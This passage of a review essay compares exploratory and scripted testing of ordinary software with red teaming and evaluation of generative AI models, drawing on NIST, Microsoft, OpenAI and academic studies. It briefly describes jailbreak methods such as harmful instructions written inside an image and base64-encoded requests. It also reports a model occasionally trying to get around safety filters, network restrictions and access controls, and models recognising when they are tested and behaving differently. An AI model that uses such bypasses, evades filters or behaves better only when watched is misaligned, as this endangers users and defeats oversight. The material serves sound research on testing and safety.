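The practitioners given 13 topics picked one, thought of a likely bias and asked for tests of it, skipping open exploration. Those without topics tried things from their own lives, such as restaurants in Seattle or sums from a child's textbook, and built topics around whatever surprised them. The supplied topics probably caused some of this difference, but the two groups also tested different systems, and each had only three people.

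The overall rate was about 0.8 failures per minute. Rastogi and colleagues compare this with 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest in earlier studies. There was no control group on the same tasks, so these figures cannot show whether the additions made people faster.

Some participants looked only for evidence that supported their hypothesis. Two who suspected that the question-answering program was bad at arithmetic did not save the sums it got right, so their records made it look worse than it was. Participants also could not always tell whether an answer was a failure. They left about 13 per cent of the question-answering results as "Not sure", compared with 3 per cent for the sentiment service. One participant asked for the most popular place to go skiing and could not decide whether the answer, "the Alps", was a failure.

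### More ideas without more failures

AdaTest tends to lead people from one failure to similar ones. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, tried to widen the search with Weaver, which uses a language model to map related concepts. Given "online toxicity", for example, it might suggest the spread of misinformation as a concept to test.

Twenty graduate students tested ChatGPT's ability to recognise a writer's attitude to feminism and to climate change. Each student had the map for one subject but not the other, and had AdaTest's suggestions for both. They tested for 25 minutes, then spent five minutes listing concepts that deserved further tests. They identified 57.6 per cent more concepts with the map, but found about 11 failures with or without it.

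Here a wider view did not lead to more failures, which limits what the CheckList result can support. The most likely reason is that AdaTest kept supplying tests, so a student who stayed in one area could keep finding failures there for 25 minutes without running out of ideas. Yang and colleagues expect that in a longer session, students without the map would run out of concepts and fall behind, but they did not test this.

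The number of concepts also rose partly because selecting a suggestion on a screen is easier than thinking of one. Still, the suggestions were relevant. For feminism, the maps contained 87 per cent of the concepts students had thought of without help, and for climate change they contained 91 per cent. A developer would also learn more from 11 failures in different areas than from 11 variations of the same failure.

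*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a later study of red teaming, describes 11 people who attacked a generative model using a tool that rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person. Those who edited the rewritten prompts more had more success (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had less (−0.68). Following up one idea may work better than collecting many, or people may have kept editing when an attack almost worked and tried another persona when they were getting nowhere. With 11 people and no random assignment, the study cannot show which explanation is right.

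Red teamers' instructions vary as widely as charters do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, only 38 of which relied on people. Some instructions just ask the tester to make the AI behave badly, while others name a single risk and divide it into subcategories. In a simulation with language models as the attackers, the broadest and the most specific descriptions of a risk both led to more successful attacks than those in between. People may respond differently to the same instructions.

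### How students test software built on language models

In the studies of human testers, the researchers chose which tools or lists people used. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers do when they can choose for themselves. It analysed 99 individual reports by students on a third-year software course. The students had worked in 21 teams, each of which built an application around a language model, such as a recipe generator or a workout planner.

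Exploratory testing was the most common way to test the model's behaviour by hand, followed by ad hoc testing and then scripted testing. Magalhaes and colleagues report this order without numbers. Most teams combined several approaches, and many also wrote automated tests for the ordinary code around the model.

The line between the two most common approaches, exploratory and ad hoc testing, is uncertain. Magalhaes and colleagues call testing exploratory if the team followed a charter or a set of goals, and ad hoc if it had no plan. But one student who called the team's testing "very exploratory" explained that they "mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results", which would describe ad hoc testing equally well. A safer conclusion is that unscripted testing was more common than scripted testing, though even that may partly reflect the course, which taught both approaches and graded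 the students on their testing. The reports do not show which approach found more faults.

The difficulties the students described are more informative than the ranking. The same prompt could produce different answers, so a test that passed once might fail the next time, and one team found that a fault was hard for a colleague to recreate. A small change in the prompt's wording could change the answer completely. Models invented facts, such as ingredients that were not in the user's photograph. Students often could not tell whether an answer was wrong or just not what they had expected.

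Scripts did not remove this last difficulty. One student said that the team had fixed its test cases in advance but still had to read each output to see whether it followed the prompt. Some teams therefore automated only what they could define exactly. Their tests checked that an answer was in the right format, and a person judged its content.

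## Findings that plausibly carry over to generative models

The students whose reports Magalhaes and colleagues analysed had no formal instruction in testing prompts, so they had to work out for themselves how well ordinary testing methods suited a language model. A finding about ordinary software should also hold for a generative model if the same cause is present. For instance, exploratory testers found far more defects per hour than scripted testers, mostly because scripted testers spent time writing test cases. A language model can write tests in seconds, as in AdaTest, so that lead may shrink or disappear.

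The table grades five other findings. A finding is well supported if its cause is present and people testing generative systems have observed the effect. It is plausible if the cause is present but the evidence for the effect is indirect, and untested if the evidence does not measure the effect.

| Finding from ordinary software | Likely cause | Transfer to generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Where failures are plentiful, people find many without prepared tests | Almost any sensible test may expose one | Well supported |
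| Testers differ, and domain knowledge decides which failures they recognise | A failure goes unreported if the tester takes it for correct behaviour | Well supported for domain knowledge, plausible for other differences |
| Several different testers find more than one tester working longer | People overlook different things | Plausible, but untested against one tester working longer |
| Charters, time limits, reports and debriefings make free testing accountable | They give the manager a record and the tester some guidance | Plausible |
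| Testers' sense of coverage is a poor guide to what they found | They judge from memory or from a list of ticked items | Untested |

Most of the evidence comes from companies and public bodies describing their own work. They know what their testers did, but they rarely compared it with an alternative.

### Finding failures without prepared tests

The Helsinki students each found several defects by exploring because jEdit had many that were easy to find. A pilot evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives some idea of how common failures are in generative applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals within a user's dietary limits, and giving travel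 advice.

Annotators read the conversations and judged whether the application had broken each task's guardrails, which are rules about what it may tell the user and what it must withhold. They recorded a violation in 49 of 267 calibrated judgements, or 18 per cent. At that rate, a tester who holds ten independent conversations has an 87 per cent chance of encountering at least one violation (1 − 0.816^10). If only one conversation in a thousand contained a violation, the chance would be 1 per cent, and unplanned probing would be a poor use of time.

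The 18 per cent covers three kinds of testing. NIST sent the applications preset prompts, had red teamers try to break the guardrails, and had other people use the applications as ordinary users would. NIST (2025) also published example scores for one application on each task. The annotators' scores for guardrail violations were as follows, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Task | Preset prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
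|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television series | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planning | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

This comes close to comparing scripted and exploratory testing on the same application. Red teaming scored higher than the preset prompts on two tasks but lower on meal planning. The eight meal-planning prompts included requests for hamburger recipes for someone with a nut allergy, for someone with coeliac disease and for meat "the more raw, the better". These prompts targeted likely weaknesses, and a short list of such prompts can evidently compete with free probing.

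The scores can't show which approach finds more failures, because each task had only one application and there was no count of distinct failures. But they suggest that violations were common enough for people to encounter them while just planning a trip or a dinner.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. Simple manual techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find an input that makes it misbehave. In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team asked in the text, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on the picture.

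Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many failures their testers found per hour or how often simple attempts found none. They also compare simple attacks with mathematically optimised ones, not exploratory testing with scripted testing. Once somebody has thought of a simple attack, such as writing instructions on a picture, a prepared list could include it too.

Free probing has a clearer advantage with failures that nobody has thought of. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the example of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. During red teaming, it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Someone designing tests from a list of known risks might have checked only what the model said and missed the change of voice.

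This finding therefore applies well to systems that still fail often. The reason for it weakens as developers fix the easy failures, and Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more effort to get past the safeguards of more robust models. Testers who work without prepared tests can still use tools. Microsoft had so many products to test that fully manual testing became impractical, and its team now uses PyRIT, a program that can vary prompts, run attacks and score the answers.

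### What testers are able to recognise

Generative models produce many failures that only someone with domain knowledge will recognise, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. For example, a tester without scientific training may miss errors in a model's instructions for a laboratory experiment because the steps are clear and well organised.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had this problem in several operations. They could use a language model to detect hate speech or sexually explicit content in another model's answers, but it was less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. When neither the red team nor a language model could judge the risk of an answer, the team had to ask specialists. Ahmad and colleagues also report that scientists helped assess how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

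These first-hand accounts describe domain knowledge helping testers recognise failures, so there is good support for expecting the same effect with generative models, but they do not measure its size. Researchers could do so by giving the same answers to specialists and non-specialists and counting the failures each group recognises. The study would also show when specialists are worth their higher cost. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve, because more capable models can make mistakes that only an advanced specialist would notice.

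Guardrail violations can be hard to judge even when the subject is an everyday one. In the NIST pilot, which covered television, food and travel, annotators initially gave 741 answers on whether an application had broken a guardrail, not counting cases where an earlier answer had ruled the question out. In 111 of the 741 (15 per cent), they could not tell.

Knowledge of the system, which mattered most in the Helsinki video study, also has a counterpart in testing language models. Someone who has tested many models knows where they tend to fail and which tests would be pointless. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may follow a harmful request written in base64, but a small model may be unable to decode it, so trying the attack there would probably waste time.

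Some expertise can be written down for other testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative or talks of self-harm. They are developing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky answers, and explain how the user might be harmed. A tester who has them has part of an oracle but can still decide what to type. The guidelines will help less if the conversation develops in a way the specialists did not foresee.

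Testers of generative models plausibly differ as much in skill, persistence and imagination as the Helsinki students did. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues compare individual testers' results, so their accounts do not show whether the choice of tester matters more than the choice of method.

### Several testers or one working longer

A second tester should help at least as much with generative models as with ordinary software, since users can write about any subject in many languages. ISTQB's April 2026 syllabus on testing AI lists assembling a diverse team as the first step of red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose testers to suit each model. It gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, while experience with misleading images and biased portrayals of people mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

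A varied group of testers can provide a range of natural voices, which one tester cannot do even with more time. In the red teaming of GPT-4o, the testers spoke with a wide range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings to develop tests of whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

However, testers with different backgrounds do not always find different failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although the final stage of training was only in English, the models refused harmful requests surprisingly well in the other languages. A team that added a Dutch speaker just to find gaps in these refusals might have gained little. The result may not hold for languages with less training text, and a Dutch tester might still object to output that an American would consider harmless.

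New testers may also need less preparation than they do for ordinary software, because most people can start typing to a chatbot at once. That would favour several short sessions over one long one. This advantage would be smaller for an application that connects the model to a company's databases and other software, because each new tester would have to learn how the parts fit together.

These examples make it plausible that a mixed group finds more than a single tester. None of them compares the group with one person working the same total hours, which is the comparison a manager with a fixed budget needs. An experiment could have five people test a model for two hours each, have other people test it alone for ten hours each, and compare how many distinct failures the group and each individual found. Outside testers may be useful even if they don't find more failures. Ahmad and colleagues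 argue that independent testers make the results more credible because they have less of a conflict of interest than the developer's own staff.

### Charters, reports and debriefings

A conversation with a language model is easier to document than a session with a text editor, because the software can save every input and answer. A saved conversation contains all the steps, unlike Jonathan Bach's report on MapMaker, but it does not record why the tester chose them or which answers she considered failures.

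ISTQB has adopted the session format almost unchanged. In one exercise, students receive a session sheet, explore whether a language model can design test cases by boundary-value analysis, and check its answers in the debriefing. The exercise suits beginners because they have already learned the technique and can tell whether a boundary value is missing. ISTQB also describes red teaming as adaptive, because testers can change their prompts immediately in response to the answers. By that description, red teaming is exploratory testing with a particular aim, although ISTQB also allows testers to work from checklists.

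The NIST red teamers worked from something close to a charter, which set a goal and gave examples but prescribed no steps. For meal planning, the goal was to make the application suggest a forbidden ingredient or withhold information it should have given. Afterwards, they received a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and whether they had started with a strategy and had to change it. It also covered whether they had come across harmful results outside the task, much as the Bachs recorded opportunity testing.

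Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions to testers looking for new risks, while its more structured campaigns specify the subjects to test, the kinds of attacker to consider and how to present results. Testers usually record each finding in a set format that includes the prompt and answer, the type of risk, and a severity rating with reasons.

This record lets OpenAI turn exploration into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, the process had four steps:

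1. Red teamers with open-ended instructions found gaps in the safeguards, such as prompts that led to misleading or sexually explicit images.
2. OpenAI selected some of these areas and used the red teamers' prompts as examples.
3. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts of the same kind.
4. A second use of GPT-4 checked whether the system refused each prompt or rewrote it acceptably before producing an image.

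Practitioners interviewed by Ghazi and colleagues had proposed the same order for ordinary software. Here a company has done it, which is good evidence that records of free probing can be detailed enough to reuse, but it is not evidence that keeping those records helped the testers find more problems.

An experiment with ordinary applications gives some support for debriefings. *More than a Judge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 testers who wrote test cases and defect reports for three applications. Language-model agents assessed the reports and told the testers how to improve them. One group received this feedback after the first application and the other only after the second. On the second application, the group that had already received feedback wrote better first reports, and there were signs that the benefit lasted to the third application.

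The Bachs saw reports get worse when they dropped the debriefings, and this experiment makes it more plausible that the lack of feedback was the cause. But the agents that gave the advice belonged to the same system that scored the reports, so testers may partly have learned to write what scores well. This is less of a concern because the system's scores agreed closely with the average ratings of six experts in earlier research. The feedback covered how clearly testers wrote and how much of the requirements they tested, but not the value of the defects they found.

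Time limits have the least evidence. ISTQB suggests that a red-team conversation might run to 15 or 20 exchanges, but that number doesn't measure effort, because a tester could finish the conversation in ten minutes or spend an afternoon on it.

The dispute over paperwork has carried over to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) requires testers of AI systems to follow the processes and documentation rules of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the standard that testers petitioned against in 2014. The planned scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red teaming, also calls for methods in line with that standard. But the 2025 specification allows both scripted and unscripted testing. Like Kaner, it classes exploratory testing as a practice that uses test-design techniques, not as a technique itself.

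Good records do not guarantee good testing. Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", because "red teaming" is loosely defined. They propose a bank of questions to guide people planning red-teaming exercises.

ISTQB suggests, as a possible acceptance criterion, that a chatbot should score at least 95 per cent in an internal red-team assessment. Testers who choose their own prompts can raise that score by asking easier questions. The pass mark is meaningful only if the prompts, or at least the rules for choosing them, stay the same, so this assessment suits scripted testing.

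Overall, the findings plausibly carry over to generative models. Organisations have shown that they can direct and record free probing of these models, but they have not measured whether testers find more or fewer failures this way.

### What testers believe they have covered

The Helsinki students misjudged their results even though they had a list of functions to test. Someone testing a language model has no such list, so her judgment of her results is likely to be even less reliable. A checklist of risks might make her more confident without leading her to test each risk more thoroughly.

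NIST asked its testers what had gone wrong, but not how well they thought they had covered the application. Their answers can be compared with the annotators' judgements. In this table, too, 10 is the highest risk.

| Source of the score | Travel advice | Television series | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers, on how many of their attacks succeeded | 1.98 | 3.13 | 1.89 |
| Annotators, on guardrail violations in red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
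| Ordinary users, on whether the application gave them false, unwanted or unsuitable information | 3.33 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| Annotators, on guardrail violations in ordinary use | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

The red teamers' scores are about half the annotators' on every task. This doesn't show that they missed half of the violations, because the two groups may score conversations differently. Suppose a red teamer tries four attacks in one conversation and one succeeds. She may correctly report a success rate of 25 per cent, while an annotator correctly marks the whole conversation as containing a violation.

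For the television application, the ordinary users' score was zero, meaning they reported no spoilers, although the annotators' score for guardrail violations was 3.26. Some of those violations may have been refusals to give harmless information, which the users would not have counted as spoilers. Users may also have missed spoilers because they had not seen the series. Users' and annotators' scores were much closer on the other two tasks, so the scores do not show that testers' impressions are generally wrong.

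The impressions are also of failures rather than coverage, so whether the finding carries over to generative models remains untested. To test this directly, researchers could ask red teamers to rate how thoroughly they had examined each type of risk. Other people could then read the saved conversations, mark which risks the red teamers had tried, and compare both the ratings and the marked risks with the failures found.

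## Where the comparison with ordinary software fails

The Helsinki researchers could compare exploratory testing with test-case-based testing because they could count defects. They could check jEdit's behaviour against its manual, repeat a test and normally get the same result, and, in the replication, match reports to a list of 48 known defects. People who test generative models often have no manual or list of known defects, and often get different results when they repeat a test, so a figure like defects per hour may mean something different for a model.

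### Deciding whether an answer is a failure

Someone looking for harmful answers first has to decide what counts as harmful, and researchers often leave that decision to the program that judges the answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five contained a new definition of harm, and 23 contained none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or whatever definition their judging program implied.

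Wan and colleagues then had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's Llama models under attack. One judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, three were classifiers, and four were different prompts for GPT-4o. One of the researchers also labelled every answer and found 48 of them harmful. For four of the judges, the published figures allow a direct comparison with these labels:

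| Judge | Answers judged harmful | Also harmful by the human labels | Labelled harmful but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 |

Only 13 answers appear in both OpenAI Moderation's total of 58 and the human total of 48, although the totals are similar. Across all eight judges, agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

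Most answers were easy to judge. All eight judges rejected 918 and accepted 10. But they split on 112, including 39 of the 48 labelled harmful, so they disagreed about most of the answers a red team is looking for.

The choice of judge could even reverse a comparison. Attacks succeeded about equally often on the two models according to the human labels (4.2 and 5.0 per cent). The HarmBench classifier rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4 per cent against 1.9), while OpenAI Moderation rated the newer one as more vulnerable (7.7 per cent against 3.5). Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of judge could also distort a comparison of exploratory and scripted testers. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so a tester who concentrated on fake news would appear to have found very little.

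The human labels cannot replace a manual either. They came from one person, and Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can judge code may not be able to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

Using more people helps, but does not remove the problem. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of each answer on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 overall, 0.82 for GPT-4o's answers, but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Alpha can be low simply because nearly all the answers deserve the same rating, so the raters may not have found Claude's answers much harder to judge.

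Wording can also influence the raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes differently worded requests for the same dangerous content that received harm ratings as much as 100 points apart. These are extreme cases, but in exploratory testing each tester words her own prompts, so two testers may cause the same failure and receive different severity ratings for it.

### Failures that appear only sometimes

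A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random starting point. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model tested.

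Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5 to 12 per cent of the verdicts changed. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in the hardware's calculations and partly to inconsistency in the judging model. Verdicts varied most on requests for copyrighted text, where it is also unclear what the model should do. The leading models are much larger than these four, so their percentages may differ.

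This variation affects the count of false reports. Suppose a model fails on a prompt in 10 per cent of runs. A developer who tries the prompt once has a 90 per cent chance of seeing a correct answer, and if she tries it ten times she still has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of seeing no failure. She might reasonably conclude that a defect reported in jEdit did not exist if she could not reproduce it, but a saved conversation with a model proves that the failure happened.

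A report about a model should therefore count as false only if the recorded answer was acceptable, the report is a duplicate, or nobody can understand it. Repeating the prompt is still useful for measuring how often the failure occurs.

Checking a repair also takes more than one run. One student in the course that Magalhaes and colleagues studied complained that the models' old faults often came back after the team had fixed them. Some of those fixes may never have worked. If a failure occurs in 20 per cent of runs and a fix has no effect, a single retest still has an 80 per cent chance of passing.

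The formula for the chance that several testers find a defect, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the number of runs needed to see a failure. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs:

1. The probability that n runs all miss it is 0.999^n.
2. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, 0.999^n must be no more than 0.05.
3. That requires n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 runs.

If n runs produce no failure, the same calculation in reverse puts the true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred clean runs give an upper limit of 1 per cent, and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

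Medical researchers use this rule when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for such research, also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. That question matters just as much for models. OpenAI Moderation recognised only 13 of the 48 answers labelled harmful. If a judge catches that share of failures, 3,000 runs without a reported failure provide only as much evidence as about 812 runs with perfect detection, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 270.

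The limit can also be much higher than the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that the rule can make an effect nobody has observed look more common than it is.

The rule applies only if the runs are a random sample of the uses in question. An exploratory tester picks prompts that she thinks might fail, so she may find a failure much sooner. But if she finds none, her session does not give a valid limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Hand-picked test cases have the same weakness. To estimate a failure rate, a company needs to run prompts drawn at random from real use, which it can do with a script.

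### Rare failures in wide use

In the jEdit experiments, a tester who found five minor defects scored higher than one who found a single critical defect, although the researchers also analysed severity separately. Counting defects equally is riskier for a model with millions of users. A tester who found 30 wrong dates would outscore one who saw the model delete a customer's files, though most companies would consider the deletion more important to know about.

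In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an example of rare failures. While monitoring Claude Opus 5 inside the company, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester who tries 100 typical tasks has a 1 per cent chance of seeing one and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance, although a million outputs would contain about 100 such attempts.

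*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests that produce no failure. Two prompts may both receive a safe answer even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful one and the other a 1 in a billion chance. The researchers therefore estimate this probability, p, for every test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores to forecast how the highest score will rise with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

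In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. The line then predicts a 4.6 per cent chance for the worst in 10,000 and 12.9 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous substances, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. An error of that size may be acceptable when the alternative is no estimate. However, the method depends on later prompts resembling the test prompts, so it cannot predict failures from a new kind of use.

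### What counts as one failure

Counting each defect only once is harder in a model than in ordinary software, because a model's failures have no clear boundaries. Suppose an exploratory tester finds 12 prompts for which a chatbot miscalculates dates, and a scripted tester finds one failing prompt on each of five subjects. Exploration wins by 12 to 5 if each failing prompt counts as a defect, but scripted testing wins by 5 to 1 if all the failures on a subject count as one.

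Even the number of tests depends on such a choice. Larsen counted 876 requests after removing any that were at least 90 per cent similar in spelling to one already on the list. A different threshold would have changed the total, and comparing spelling can miss duplicates that have the same meaning but share few words.

Estimates of how many failures remain also depend on what counts as the same failure, because capture-recapture calculates them from the overlap between two searches. If only identical prompts count as the same failure, two testers will have almost none in common and the estimate will be enormous, whereas counting all harmful advice as one failure will make their findings overlap completely and the testing look complete.

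The counting method also influences how people design automated attacks. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, observe that programs that learn by trial and error tend to find successful attacks that are similar in meaning. They therefore reward their own program for variety as well as success. The method in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also takes novelty and reproducibility into account. Both choices are sensible, but programs with different scoring rules are not performing the same task.

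When a programmer corrects a line of jEdit's code and five symptoms disappear, the five reports probably described one defect. That inference is less reliable for a generative model, because developers often change a model by training it further, which can affect many behaviours at once. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but slightly more vulnerable to two kinds of manipulation and slightly more likely to give discouraging or moralising answers. Sonnet 5 is a new model rather than a repair of one fault, so the comparison shows only that improvements and setbacks can occur together. A count of repaired failures would leave out the setbacks, which testers can find only by repeating a wide range of earlier tests.

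### Programs that write, run and adapt tests

A language model can do most of the writing that made scripted testing slow. In their simulation of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues had a model write 100 attack prompts for each of 45 versions of the instructions. They refined the prompts with a program and sent them to five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A person typing one prompt a minute would need 375 hours just to enter them.

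People still influenced the results through the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of it.

An automated red-teaming program can adapt its attacks to earlier results without drawing on a person's knowledge. In the software experiments, adaptation and human knowledge went together. If human explorers do better than a fixed list of prompts, either could be the reason. Researchers would need a third group, an adaptive program, to separate the two effects.

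The largest dataset on people and automation comes from Crucible, a public site where users try to break the protections of language models in set challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

| How a user worked on a challenge | Share solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| Partly automated | 63.1% |
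| Fully automated | 76.9% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |

People working by hand were sometimes faster. On certain challenges that required creative reasoning, those who succeeded often did so about five times as fast.

Automation probably helped, but the table does not show by how much. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write a program may have been more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who had automated. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models for the less obvious cases. Anyone who gave up after five tries was therefore likely to be counted as a manual failure, which lowered the success rate for manual work.

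The challenges also avoided the oracle problem, because each had a definite goal and software checked whether the user had reached it. The results provide little evidence about which approach is better at finding failures that nobody has thought of.

Language models have since attempted similar challenges without a person directing each step. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which models solved up to 61 per cent of 70 challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult tasks.

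*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such ratios are hard to interpret. The average entrant in an open competition may be inexperienced, so the results may understate what a professional red team would achieve. Automated attacks also tend to make far more attempts, each at a much lower cost. On Crucible, 41 per cent of users never solved a challenge, so the average there is a poor guide to what experts can do.

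People and programs also find different failures. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), automated methods find effective inputs that no person would naturally type, while people have invented strategies that worked on several models but that automated methods did not produce. This supports using both, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each.

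### Models that recognise a test

jEdit has the same defects whether a student is testing it or a programmer is using it for work. A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to say whether each of 746 recorded conversations came from a test or from real use. They measured the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would produce 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors.

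These figures show what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider during a test whether they are being tested. Recognising a test also may not change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently.

The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research that changed how strongly models represented being tested, and the size and direction of the effect on behaviour varied between models. Adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of some open models, but in other research it changed how often models took covert actions.

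*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic as finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, especially cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But it may also use the same signs to recognise malicious requests, in which case suppressing them would weaken a safeguard that works in real use too. Anthropic reported that test recognition had increased significantly in Sonnet 5 but had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

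Modest effects can still make an assessment unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be trustworthy.

A harmful answer still counts if the model recognises that it is being tested, but a lack of failures is less reassuring, because the 3/n limit then applies only to situations that look like tests. Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has detected that its actions will have no consequences. Nobody knows whether prepared prompts or free probing is more affected. Models may recognise published prompts from their training, but an exploratory tester's unusual questions may be just as easy to recognise as a test.

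### Differences of degree and of kind

A tester of ordinary software could reply that all this is familiar. Våga and Amland had no specifications for their web publishing system, and Jonathan Bach did not know which details MapMaker should show at each zoom level. Programs that depend on timing or free memory also fail intermittently. In earlier research by Wang and colleagues, six experienced testers showed only moderate consistency when they rated the quality of ordinary test reports, although they were not judging whether the defects were real. Programs have also generated tests for other programs for decades, as in the search-based testing at Blekinge.

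The reply is right about missing specifications, intermittent failures, rare failures and automation. These are differences of degree, and researchers can allow for them by using several judges, repeating each test and counting all the hours and computing costs. The degree still matters, because a jEdit tester could run most tests once and check the result against the manual, whereas someone testing a model may need hundreds of runs and a panel of specialists to establish a single failure rate.

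Failures that arise in the model itself cannot be counted in the same way as defects in ordinary software. If two testers disagree about whether they have found the same defect in jEdit, a developer can settle the matter by finding the fault in the code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and developers usually cannot identify which ones caused a particular failure. Researchers can make a comparison fair by agreeing on a rule for grouping failures before they start, but another reasonable rule might produce a different winner. Faults in the ordinary code around a model, such as a filter that fails to load, can still be counted in the usual way.

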